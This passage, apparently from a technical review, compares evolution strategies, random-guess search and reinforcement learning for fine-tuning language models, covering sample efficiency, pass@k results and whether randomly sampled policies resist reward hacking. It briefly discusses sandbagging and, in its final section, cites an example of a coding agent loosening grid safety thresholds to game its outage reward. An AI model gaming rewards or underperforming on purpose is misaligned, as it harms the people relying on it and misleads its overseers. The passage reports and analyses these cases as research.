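Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2) as networks grow, the smoothing stops mattering and the gradient of J converges to the ordinary gradient of R. The length of the noise, σ√d, then goes to zero, so the copies approach the centre. The difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to σ√d, or faster for very smooth rewards. The proof allows jumps in the reward, provided the reward is smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights. It also assumes that the reward does not grow too fast far away and that the length of its gradient does not grow with d.

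If σ shrinks in proportion to d^(−1/2), higher derivatives contribute to the update however large the network becomes. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth rewards.

For a model with four billion weights, d^(−1/2) is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* used σ = 0.0015 on a model of this size, about 95 times as much, and Qiu and colleagues used 0.001, about 63 times as much. These ratios don't establish that evolution strategies on language models are far from gradient ascent, because the theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger networks and sets no threshold for any one of them. The same values of d and σ can belong to a sequence in which σ shrinks fast enough or to one in which it doesn't. For a given model, the difference between the two methods depends on how sharply the reward curves, which d^(−1/2) doesn't measure. In addition,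 d includes directions along which the reward is flat, where noise adds to the length of the vector without affecting the score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found that nearly all directions in its models behaved as if they were flat.

So the question needs measurements. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* provides some for EGGROLL. Because EGGROLL's rank-r noise is not Gaussian, the derivation above does not quite apply. For a smooth reward and a small σ, the average update is

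$$\nabla R + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + \frac{\sigma^2}{r}\,D$$

plus smaller terms. The middle term is the ordinary effect of smoothing. D is an extra combination of third derivatives that arises because the rank is limited, and it need not be the gradient of anything. In that case the average update does not climb any fixed objective, smoothed or otherwise. The paper constructs a reward on 2 × 2 matrices where this does real damage: with σ = 1 and rank 1, the average update pushes the weights away from a point that is a local maximum of both the reward and its smoothed version. With rank 2 the point attracts again. For quadratic rewards, both correction terms vanish and the average update equals the ordinary gradient at any rank and any σ.

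The researchers measured the size of these effects in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. They perturbed 16 × 16 blocks of the model, averaged over 8,192 random directions, and compared the result with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosine between the two was 0.980 to 0.984 at every rank from 1 to 8. Sampling error alone accounts for the shortfall from 1, since the paper's variance formula gives about 0.981 at rank 1 and 0.984 at rank 8 for that many directions, even if the average update is exactly the gradient.

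This is good evidence for the noisy-gradient view, but only for 256 weights at a time. The evidence also comes from measuring the model's error in predicting text, which varies smoothly with the weights, whereas most training of this kind uses right-or-wrong rewards. In full training runs, raising the rank from 1 to 8 did not consistently help. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent. The usual σ is therefore within a factor of four of a value at which training fails, so curvature is not negligible at the scale of the whole model.

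### Selection without averaging

None of this analysis carries over to random guessing, which never moves its centre and so climbs neither R nor J.

A genetic algorithm judges each network by its own score, so it can keep one on a narrow peak, particularly if it carries the best network over unchanged. Lehman and colleagues point out that robustness can still arise indirectly. When mutations are large and the best network is not carried over unchanged, evolution tends to favour networks whose offspring still work. Their humanoid results suggest that this effect was weak in the algorithm they tested.

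Dailey and colleagues tried a hybrid of selection and evolution strategies on the Sudoku task. They took the best of the 30 noise vectors, shrank it to the length of a normal update, and moved the centre along it. The model improved, but less than it did with the full average. Even the single best vector therefore points partly uphill, but averaging preserves the expected size of the useful part of the noise while cancelling much of the rest.

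### Whether the trained models differ

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found that evolution strategies and GRPO reached comparable accuracy on four tasks. Their weight changes were almost perpendicular, which the paper attributes to random drift under evolution strategies. Yet models made by mixing the two sets of weights in various proportions were about as accurate as the two trained models, or more accurate. This suggests that both methods had reached the same broad region of good weights.

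Differences appear when a model gets several attempts at each question. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* gave both methods the same amount of computation. It trained three models on school mathematics problems and tested them on six tasks, and trained a fourth on harder problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The averages, in per cent, were:

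| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | pass@1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
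| | pass@32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

In every row, GRPO did better with one attempt and evolution strategies did better with 32. GRPO reduced pass@32 for three of the four models. During training, it made one model's word choice much more predictable, while evolution strategies had little effect on it. But the gaps are small, and a method that changes a model less will preserve more of its original variety. On the 7-billion-parameter model, evolution strategies slightly lowered pass@1 and left pass@32 almost unchanged.

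*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection. Qiu is a co-author and works in the same laboratory. On school mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model trained with evolution strategies correctly answered 84 questions that the original model had got wrong, compared with 52 for reinforcement learning. It failed on 24 questions that the original had got right, compared with 106 for reinforcement learning. If it had merely learned less, it would not have gained more questions. For this model and larger ones, up to 32 billion weights, other groups had trained and published the reinforcement learning models, so the training recipes may differ in other ways too.

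The reason the methods differ here is less certain. Hayes and colleagues credit the smoothed objective, which they believe pushes the weights into flat regions where the model keeps more of its original knowledge. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* points to the variety among the noisy copies. If one copy solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds when each tries once is 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for two attempts by a single model with a 50 per cent success rate. But this is an advantage of the population, and training returns only the model at its centre. The paper proves that the central model can gain this advantage under certain conditions, but does not prove that real training runs meet them.

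How the models generate answers during training might also explain the result. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a successful answer, which directly concentrates the model's output. In the procedure of Qiu and colleagues, each copy always picks its most probable token, so the score depends on which token ranks first, not on the size of its lead. This weakens the pressure to make the model more certain. Hayes and colleagues used the software from that work, and if they kept this setting, part of the difference may come from the decoding. Training the same model at several values of σ and measuring pass@k each time would show whether smoothing is responsible, but neither study did this.

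## How many trials the search needs

A trial is one scored attempt by one network, such as an episode for the walker or an answer from a language model. Critics who call evolution strategies inefficient usually mean that these methods need many trials. Training also uses arithmetic, memory and wall-clock time, and evolution strategies compare better with gradient-based training on some of these than on others.

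A language model with P weights uses about 2PL arithmetic operations to write an answer of L tokens, and backpropagating through that answer takes about 4PL more. Evolution strategies don't backpropagate, so they need only the 2PL. GRPO backpropagates and also runs a reference model, for a total of 8PL. PPO runs and trains a value network as well, for 14PL. Gan and Isola use these figures to set the compute budgets for their experiments. With the same amount of arithmetic, evolution strategies can score four times as many answers as GRPO and seven times as many as PPO. They also need much less memory, because they don't store activations or gradients.

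Wall-clock time depends on how many trials can run at once. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 657 minutes on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, according to figures that Mania and colleagues collected. Eighty times as many cores cut the time by a factor of 66, while total processor time rose from 197 to 240 hours. The policy gradient method TRPO takes about a day. Extra cores do not reduce the number of episodes, however. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a single physical robot has to run its episodes one after another, so whether a method is usable there depends on how many trials it needs.

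### What theory says about the number of weights

Suppose the reward rises along a straight slope with gradient g, and the scores contain no luck. Each copy's score then shows how far its noise points along g, and nothing about any other direction. The average of N noise vectors, each weighted by its score, has a cosine with g of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d+1}}$$

For the walker's 404 weights and 100 copies, this is 0.45. For four billion weights and 30 copies, it is 0.00009, so less than one hundred-millionth of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* derives an equivalent result for updates that use z-scores.

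The sideways movement does no harm on a straight slope, but on a curved reward it carries the centre downhill, so the search needs shorter steps and more of them. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that search along random directions usually needs at most about d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015) studied the case of noisy scores in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*. They showed that with two scores per random direction, the error after a given number of steps is at most about √d times as large as with gradients, and that no method restricted to such scores can do much better. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, matching the accuracy of gradients again takes about d times as many steps. Both results apply to convex problems, where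 the reward has a single hill.

These theorems compare random search with a method that can compute the gradient of the score. Policy gradient methods can only estimate that gradient from noisy actions, and their estimates get worse as episodes get longer. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) compares adding noise to the weights with adding noise to the actions. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, the number of trials needed grows with the square of the number of weights for weight noise, and with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length for action noise.

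Ignoring constants, weight noise and action noise need the same number of trials when d = pH², where d is the number of weights, p the number of action dimensions and H the number of steps. The walker has 4 motors and runs for 1,000 steps, so pH² is four million, and weight noise should need far fewer trials to train its 404 weights. For a language model with 1.5 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens, pH² is only a million if each token counts as one action dimension, and the formula favours action noise by a factor of about two million. That factor is not a forecast, because the formula omits constants and a token is not a continuous quantity like a torque. But Qiu and colleagues cite this work for the long-held assumption that weight noise would be hopeless for very large models.

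### Networks trained from scratch

Early experiments on simulated robots gave mixed results on how many samples were needed. Mania and colleagues compared their augmented random search with the figures Salimans and colleagues had published for evolution strategies and TRPO. The table shows how many million simulator steps each method took to reach a fixed score.

| Robot | Evolution strategies | TRPO | Augmented random search |
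|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.39 | 4.59 | 0.06 |
| Hopper | 31.6 | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.59 |
| Walker2d | 37.9 | 4.81 | 8.14 |

Evolution strategies needed fewer steps than TRPO on two robots and seven to eight times as many on the other two. Augmented random search, which trains small linear policies, needed fewer steps than TRPO on three of the four. It got the humanoid walking in about 16 hours of processor time, roughly a fifteenth of what evolution strategies used on 1,440 cores.

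The number of weights explains only part of this. On Walker2d, the search took 392,000 episodes to reach a target score without rescaling the readings. Rescaling them reduced this to 89,600, and using only the best directions reduced it to 24,000, all with the same number of weights in the policy.

Gradient-based methods were ahead on other tests. After a million steps on Walker2d, PPO averaged about 3,500 points and augmented random search 894. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic, a gradient-based method that learns from old episodes as well as new ones, had reached about 11,500 and augmented random search 5,024. Mania and colleagues also criticise how the field measures the number of samples a method needs, including in their own tables. Researchers try many settings but count only the episodes of the best run, although anyone facing a new task would have to run the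 tuning episodes too.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train agents on Atari games for an hour on 720 cores. A3C, the standard policy gradient method of the time, took a day on 32 cores, about the same processor time. Evolution strategies scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. They needed several times as much play, but skipping backpropagation and the value function saved about as much computation as the extra play used. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues processed a billion frames of a game in about an hour on 720 cores, or four hours on one desktop computer. DQN, an older gradient-based method, needed only 200 million frames but took seven to ten days.

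Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a recurrent language model from scratch, using only 8-bit whole numbers in its computations. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 copies while keeping the batch at 16 pieces of text per update. The model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained with backpropagation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This doesn't show which training method is better, because the two networks had different designs and the Transformer used plain gradient descent without the refinements that are now usual. Both results are poor, since good language models need about one bit per byte or less. The experiment shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, given large populations. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that methods which test only one direction per update are unsuitable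 for such training.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per update on models with billions of weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 100 updates with 30 copies each raised a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 20.5 to 75.1 per cent. If every weight added to the number of trials needed, as in the theory's worst case, so few trials could not have produced this gain.

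Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the number of trials needed depends on the difficulty of the problem, not the number of weights. For example, if a model multiplies its input by one weight, replacing that weight with the sum of two doubles the number of weights but leaves the problem unchanged, because only the sum affects the output. Evolution strategies behave exactly as before if the noise is suitably rescaled.

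The same idea explains the language models. Suppose the reward curves equally in r directions and is flat in all the others, and the gradient lies within those r directions. Random movement in the curved directions lowers the reward, while random movement in the flat ones leaves it unchanged. For small noise and exact scores, if each method takes its best step length, the expected gain from one update of evolution strategies, as a fraction of the gain from one exact gradient step, is

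$$\frac{N}{N+r+1}$$

The formula does not include the total number of weights. An update with 30 copies makes 23 per cent of the progress of an exact gradient step if r is 100, and 0.3 per cent if r is 10,000. If all four billion directions are curved, which is the pessimistic case of Nesterov and Spokoiny, the update makes less than a hundred-millionth of the progress of an exact step.

By the same formula, a population of N needs (N + r + 1)/N updates of N trials each to match one exact gradient step, or N + r + 1 trials in all. As long as N is much smaller than r, doubling the population roughly halves the number of updates but barely changes the number of trials, so it mainly saves time on parallel hardware. Once N is well above r, further copies are mostly wasted because they barely reduce the number of updates.

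Several findings suggest that r is small for a pretrained model. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. Gan and Isola add that these directions have many near-equivalents, which makes random noise more likely to point partly along one of them. They also cite *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, in which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 numbers.

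*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* offers less direct evidence. If the reward were flat in every direction, the weights would drift at random, and their squared distance from the start would grow by α²d/N per update. Over 500 updates, the measured growth was 96.4 per cent of this. The paper suggests that the missing 3.6 per cent may reflect directions that matter to the task, where curvature holds the weights back. But 3.6 per cent of four billion directions is about 145 million, and if those were all equally curved, the formula would predict almost no progress with 30 copies. So either a few are much more sharply curved than the rest, or the shortfall has another cause.

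Flat directions therefore don't increase the number of trials the search needs. However, changes along a direction that is flat for Countdown may harm the model's other abilities.

### Good models close to a pretrained one

Gan and Isola measured how easy it is to improve a pretrained model by pure chance. They define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that random noise raises the score s by at least m:

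$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

Random guessing then needs an average of 1/δ(m) draws to find such an improvement. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.001, the density rose with model size for every margin tried. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original, compared with 64 per cent of copies of the largest. On Countdown, the share rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

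If accuracy sloped evenly around the original model, about half of its perturbed copies would beat it. Shares above half suggest that the large models sit in a slight dip in accuracy, where most nearby models are better. Pretraining does not prevent this, because it minimises average error over all kinds of text and can leave a model below its best on any particular task. A model in such a dip can gain accuracy from a change in its weights that isn't aimed at the task. Gan and Isola suggest that this may partly explain why models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes improve even when the rewards are random.

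They reproduced the effect in a toy model that predicts the next value of a curve. They added noise to its weights 1,000 times and looked for copies that correctly continued a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise barely changed the predictions and no copy came close. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining on lines alone, the original model was already almost perfect and noise could not improve it. Noise therefore seems to produce better copies when the model has had varied pretraining but has not yet mastered the task.

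RandOpt depends on these neighbours. It scores 5,000 noisy copies once and lets the best 50 vote. In this selection from Gan and Isola's results, in per cent, the columns marked "vote" take the most common of many answers:

| Model and task | Before | Before, vote | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, vote | RandOpt, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, GSM8K | 39.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
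| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, chemistry | 27.2 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, ordering a story | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

RandOpt looks strong in mathematics and weaker in chemistry when compared with single answers from GRPO. Much of its lead comes from voting. Evolution strategies scored higher than RandOpt in both GSM8K comparisons when they also used voting. On Countdown with the OLMo model, RandOpt still did better than PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, which all reached about 79 per cent with 50 votes each.

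The budgets were also less equal than the paper's description suggests. Based on the paper's formulas and settings, PPO got about half as much computation as RandOpt. GRPO got about four fifths as much as RandOpt if the batch size of 1,024 is the number of answers, and more than six times as much if it is the number of questions.

About three fifths of RandOpt's gain with the 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K came from correcting the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. Gan and Isola separated problems the original model had got wrong from those it had solved but answered in the wrong format. RandOpt added 19.0 percentage points by correcting the format and 12.3 by correcting the answer, and lost 0.7 on problems the original had got right. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from correcting the format.

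Another possible explanation is sandbagging, in which training has taught a model to perform below its ability and noise in the weights disrupts that behaviour. Gan and Isola think this unlikely. RandOpt also raised the base version of OLMo 3 from 9.8 to 30.2 per cent on Countdown, and that model's published training data and methods include no deliberate training to underperform.

RandOpt fails where good neighbours are scarce, as they are around random weights and small models. On Countdown, it did nothing for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, helped little at 0.5 billion, and became effective at about 1.5 billion. Its advantage is speed: 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors and brought the 7-billion-weight OLMo model to 70 per cent on Countdown.

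Accuracy levels off as the number of guesses grows, and Gan and Isola leave open how far this kind of search can take a model beyond its existing abilities. Repeated updates can go further than one round of guessing because each starts from where the last one ended. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to raise a 3-billion-weight model's score on Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent, and a 14-billion-weight model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent, but they did not try a single round of guessing on either task.

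### What right-or-wrong scoring costs

So far the scores have been exact and varied smoothly. Most language model training scores each answer 1 or 0, which affects how many copies the search needs.

A question can influence the update only if some copies answer it correctly and others don't. Otherwise it adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes it. If each copy has an independent chance p of answering correctly, the probability of mixed results among N copies is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For a hard question with p = 0.01, this is 26 per cent with 30 copies. GRPO has the same problem within each group of answers, and with a group of 8 the probability is 8 per cent.

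Before training, the smallest model that Qiu and colleagues used solved 0.1 per cent of its Countdown puzzles. If all the puzzles were equally hard for it, its 30 copies would differ on only about 6 of the 200 training questions. A reward that gives partial credit helps at this stage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* describes a version of the Countdown reward that gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, so the copies can differ in score before any of them solves a puzzle.

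Luck in the scores also makes the search less efficient. According to the analysis in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, the average step along the gradient shrinks in proportion to how much luck widens the spread of the scores, while the random drift of the other weights does not shrink. Researchers can use additional answers either to reduce luck, by testing each copy on more questions, or to test more copies.

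In the paper's formula for a straight slope, the strength of the signal depends on N × s, where N is the number of copies and s is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from the weights. Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the copies' true accuracies have one of 0.05, so that luck adds about 100 times as much variance to one answer as the weights do. With 30 copies answering 200 questions each, s is 0.67 and N × s is 20. With 6,000 copies answering one question each, s is 0.01 and N × s is 59. The second arrangement gets about three times as much signal from the same 6,000 answers.

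By this reasoning, it is better to test many copies on a few questions each. Qiu and colleagues tested fewer copies on more questions each because it was faster, but EGGROLL makes testing many copies practical.

For right-or-wrong rewards, *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives an upper limit of 2/σ² on the curvature in any single direction, regardless of the number of weights. This limit alone does not justify small populations for models of any size, because the number of trials depends on the total curvature over all directions. A small population can work only if most directions are nearly flat.

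### Accuracy against reinforcement learning

Four studies trained language models on Countdown with both evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. Their accuracies, in per cent, disagree widely:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | Best reinforcement learning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| | Gan and Isola | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 31.0 |
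| | Gan and Isola | 44.2 | 27.5 |
| | *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| | *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| | Gan and Isola | 60.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | 78.6 | 74.5 |

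For the two Llama models, the studies' results for evolution strategies differ by no more than two points, but their reinforcement learning results differ by 23 and 41 points. In Gan and Isola's run, GRPO lowered the larger Llama model's score from 10.8 to 10.0 per cent, while Qiu and colleagues reached 51.3 per cent with GRPO on the same model. Which method does better on these models depends mostly on how well the reinforcement learning worked. This supports Qiu and colleagues' claim that evolution strategies are easier to set up. They used the same evolution strategies settings for every model, but had to search for good settings for PPO and some versions of GRPO.

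For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, both columns vary, so something besides GRPO must differ. Even before training, the model scored 0.7 per cent in one study and 6.7 in another, which points to differences in prompts or scoring. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, putting the questions in the chat format that Qwen models expect and storing the weights in a 16-bit number format with finer steps improved the results with evolution strategies. The paper reports the highest accuracy on validation questions at any point in training, which makes both methods look better, while Qiu and colleagues tested on separate questions after a fixed number of updates.

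Rounding may explain why the number format matters. Qiu and colleagues add each copy's contribution to the weights separately, and with their settings each contribution typically changes a weight by about 0.00002. In the coarser format, bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so many of these changes would be lost to rounding. In the finer format the gap is about 0.000015, which is smaller than the typical change.

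On other tasks the gaps are smaller. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* found GRPO ahead by about 3 to 4 points on three sets of mathematics problems with the Qwen model. With the Llama model, GRPO led on two of the three and evolution strategies on GSM8K. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found evolution strategies ahead on all four of its tasks after 300 updates, but behind on chemistry after 100:

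| Task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 updates | Evolution strategies, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The number of updates is a poor measure of how many samples each method needs. With 30 copies and 200 questions, each update of evolution strategies took 6,000 answers, so 100 updates took 600,000 and 300 took 1.8 million. GRPO went through the 200 questions 20 times with 8 answers to each, for a total of 32,000. Evolution strategies therefore used 19 to 56 times as many answers to reach roughly comparable accuracy. Even with GRPO's backpropagation included, they did about 6 to 19 times as much arithmetic. More training might not have helped GRPO much, since the paper reports that both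 methods had converged.

Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers, about 3 million over a full run, and evolution strategies did better on all seven models. That is hard to reconcile with GRPO's performance on 32,000 answers in the other study. Qwen3 is newer and stronger, which may explain some of the difference. But the Llama results suggest that some of the reinforcement learning runs in the earlier comparison stalled well below what the method can achieve, in which case extra answers would have made little difference.

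Qiu and colleagues also compared evolution strategies with models that other groups had trained using carefully tuned reinforcement learning, and the advantage disappeared. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, three checkpoints trained with evolution strategies scored 76.6 to 80.6 per cent, and three reinforcement learning models scored 78.0 to 80.6. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the checkpoints scored 20.0 to 33.3 per cent and the reinforcement learning models 6.7 to 33.3. The AIME has 30 questions, so the checkpoints' scores differ by at most four questions. One of the reinforcement learning models was also trained on different data, a collection of problems assembled by its developers.

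## Whether randomly sampled solutions are safer than climbed ones

Two policies can earn the same score in different ways, so one training method may be safer than another even when both reach the same accuracy. Some searches draw a policy's weights at random, while others climb, improving a policy step by step. The argument for random sampling is that the weights are drawn without using the reward, so the resulting policy should exploit a flaw in the reward only by accident. Climbing methods include policy gradients, as well as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, which start each round from the results of the last. Only random guessing and RandOpt sample in the strict sense.

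### A bound for independent draws

Call a weight setting bad if the designer would reject the policy it produces, whatever its score, and let p be the probability that a single draw is bad. The best of N draws can be bad only if at least one of the N is bad. The probability of that is

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

The bound holds for any reward, however flawed, because it allows for the worst case, in which every bad policy outscores every good one.

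RandOpt typically draws N = 5,000 samples. If p = 10⁻⁶, the probability that the best draw is bad is at most 0.5 per cent. If p = 10⁻³, the bound Np is 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, and the exact chance that at least one draw is bad is 99.3 per cent. If the flawed reward ranks bad policies highest, one of them will almost certainly come first, although the other members of RandOpt's committee of 50 would usually outvote the five or so bad ones.

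So the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of p. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 10⁻⁶, a researcher would have to inspect about 3 million sampled networks, 600 times as many as the search draws, and find nothing wrong with any of them. Inspecting only the network that the search returns would be far less work. Both approaches require that inspection can recognise a bad policy.

The bound also requires N to be fixed in advance. Suppose one draw in a million reaches a target score by exploiting a flaw, and one in ten million reaches it by doing the task properly. Someone who keeps drawing until a policy reaches the target will get a bad one 91 per cent of the time, even though p is only a millionth. This calculation is the relevant one for comparing a sampled policy with a climbed one of equal score, because the sampled policy's chance of being bad is the proportion of bad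 policies among all draws that earn that score.

Researchers often express the strength of a selection as a KL divergence. If u is a draw's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single draw has density 1 at every u and the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). The divergence between them is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 5,000 draws this is about 7.5 nats. The formula is exact if no two draws tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. The formula measures the choice among networks, not how far the chosen network's outputs have moved.

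The density Nu^(N−1) never exceeds N, so selection makes any kind of policy at most N times as likely as before, which is the Np bound again. A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker, because it restricts only an average. A method allowed a KL divergence of 7.5 nats from the sampler can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 59 per cent. Taking the best of 5,000 draws, which has about the same divergence, can raise it to at most 0.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore lacks this guarantee, even at the same divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. The strictest of them corresponds to the cap of N on the density.

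The bound no longer holds once a search restarts from its own winners, because the next round's draws then depend on the reward. A hack might have ten independent parts, each of which appears in one draw in ten and adds a little to the score. All ten appear together in one draw in ten billion, so the chance of finding the complete hack in 5,000 random draws is one in two million. A climbing search might instead take the best of 30 draws, perturb it while keeping the parts it already has, and repeat. It would almost always have the complete hack within ten rounds, or 300 draws. Climbing learns useful skills in the same way, so it can reach policies that sampling never would.

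Another reason the bound does not cover evolution strategies is that they return the centre of the population, which is not one of the draws. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, 500 updates of random drift alone would move the centre about twice as far from the starting model as a typical noisy copy lies from its centre. In a model with billions of weights, the original sampler almost never draws a network that far away. Even a very small p at the start therefore does not limit what the trained model does.

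### Quantilizers and weak optimisation

Jessica Taylor built the same principle into a proposal for artificial agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains her motivation with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximised its winnings would do so even if this caused a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as those of human demonstrators. It ranks these actions by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the demonstrators, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

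A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the demonstrators. Taking the single best of N draws gives the same kind of guarantee with q = 1/N. If each draw is bad with probability p, the best one is bad with probability at most Np. Picking at random among the best K draws lowers that bound to Np/K. With p = 10⁻³, N = 5,000 and K = 50, the chosen policy is bad at most 10 per cent of the time. The bound for the single best draw would be 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

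Critics reply that a quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimiser that can choose only among strategies with a description of log₂(1/q) bits, or about 12 bits for q = 1/5,000. On this view, the safety comes from optimising weakly, and a designer could get the same safety by restricting an ordinary optimiser. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, and some reasons for trusting human demonstrators don't apply to a language model with noise in its weights.

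In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal argument for weak optimisation. They consider agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. An agent that knows nothing about its environment does little good or harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random network falls over and stays there. But under their conditions, a very capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, because those shutdowns count as outages.

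They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that for a suitable proxy, some intermediate strength of optimisation does better than the ignorant baseline. The theorem uses a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the baseline, and it holds whichever algorithm does the optimising. It is therefore a reason to prefer weak search to strong search, but not to prefer random search to gradients. It also doesn't show how to find the right strength. The premise that random behaviour is harmless doesn't apply to RandOpt, whose random networks are slight variations on a capable model.

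### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The classic comparison of sampling and training under a flawed score is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It is now dated, since it used GPT-3 models, and it sampled answers rather than weights. A reward model with 6 billion weights replaced human judges and supplied the true score. The researchers used its comparisons of 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller models, which served as the proxy reward. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) or by training the model with PPO.

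In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

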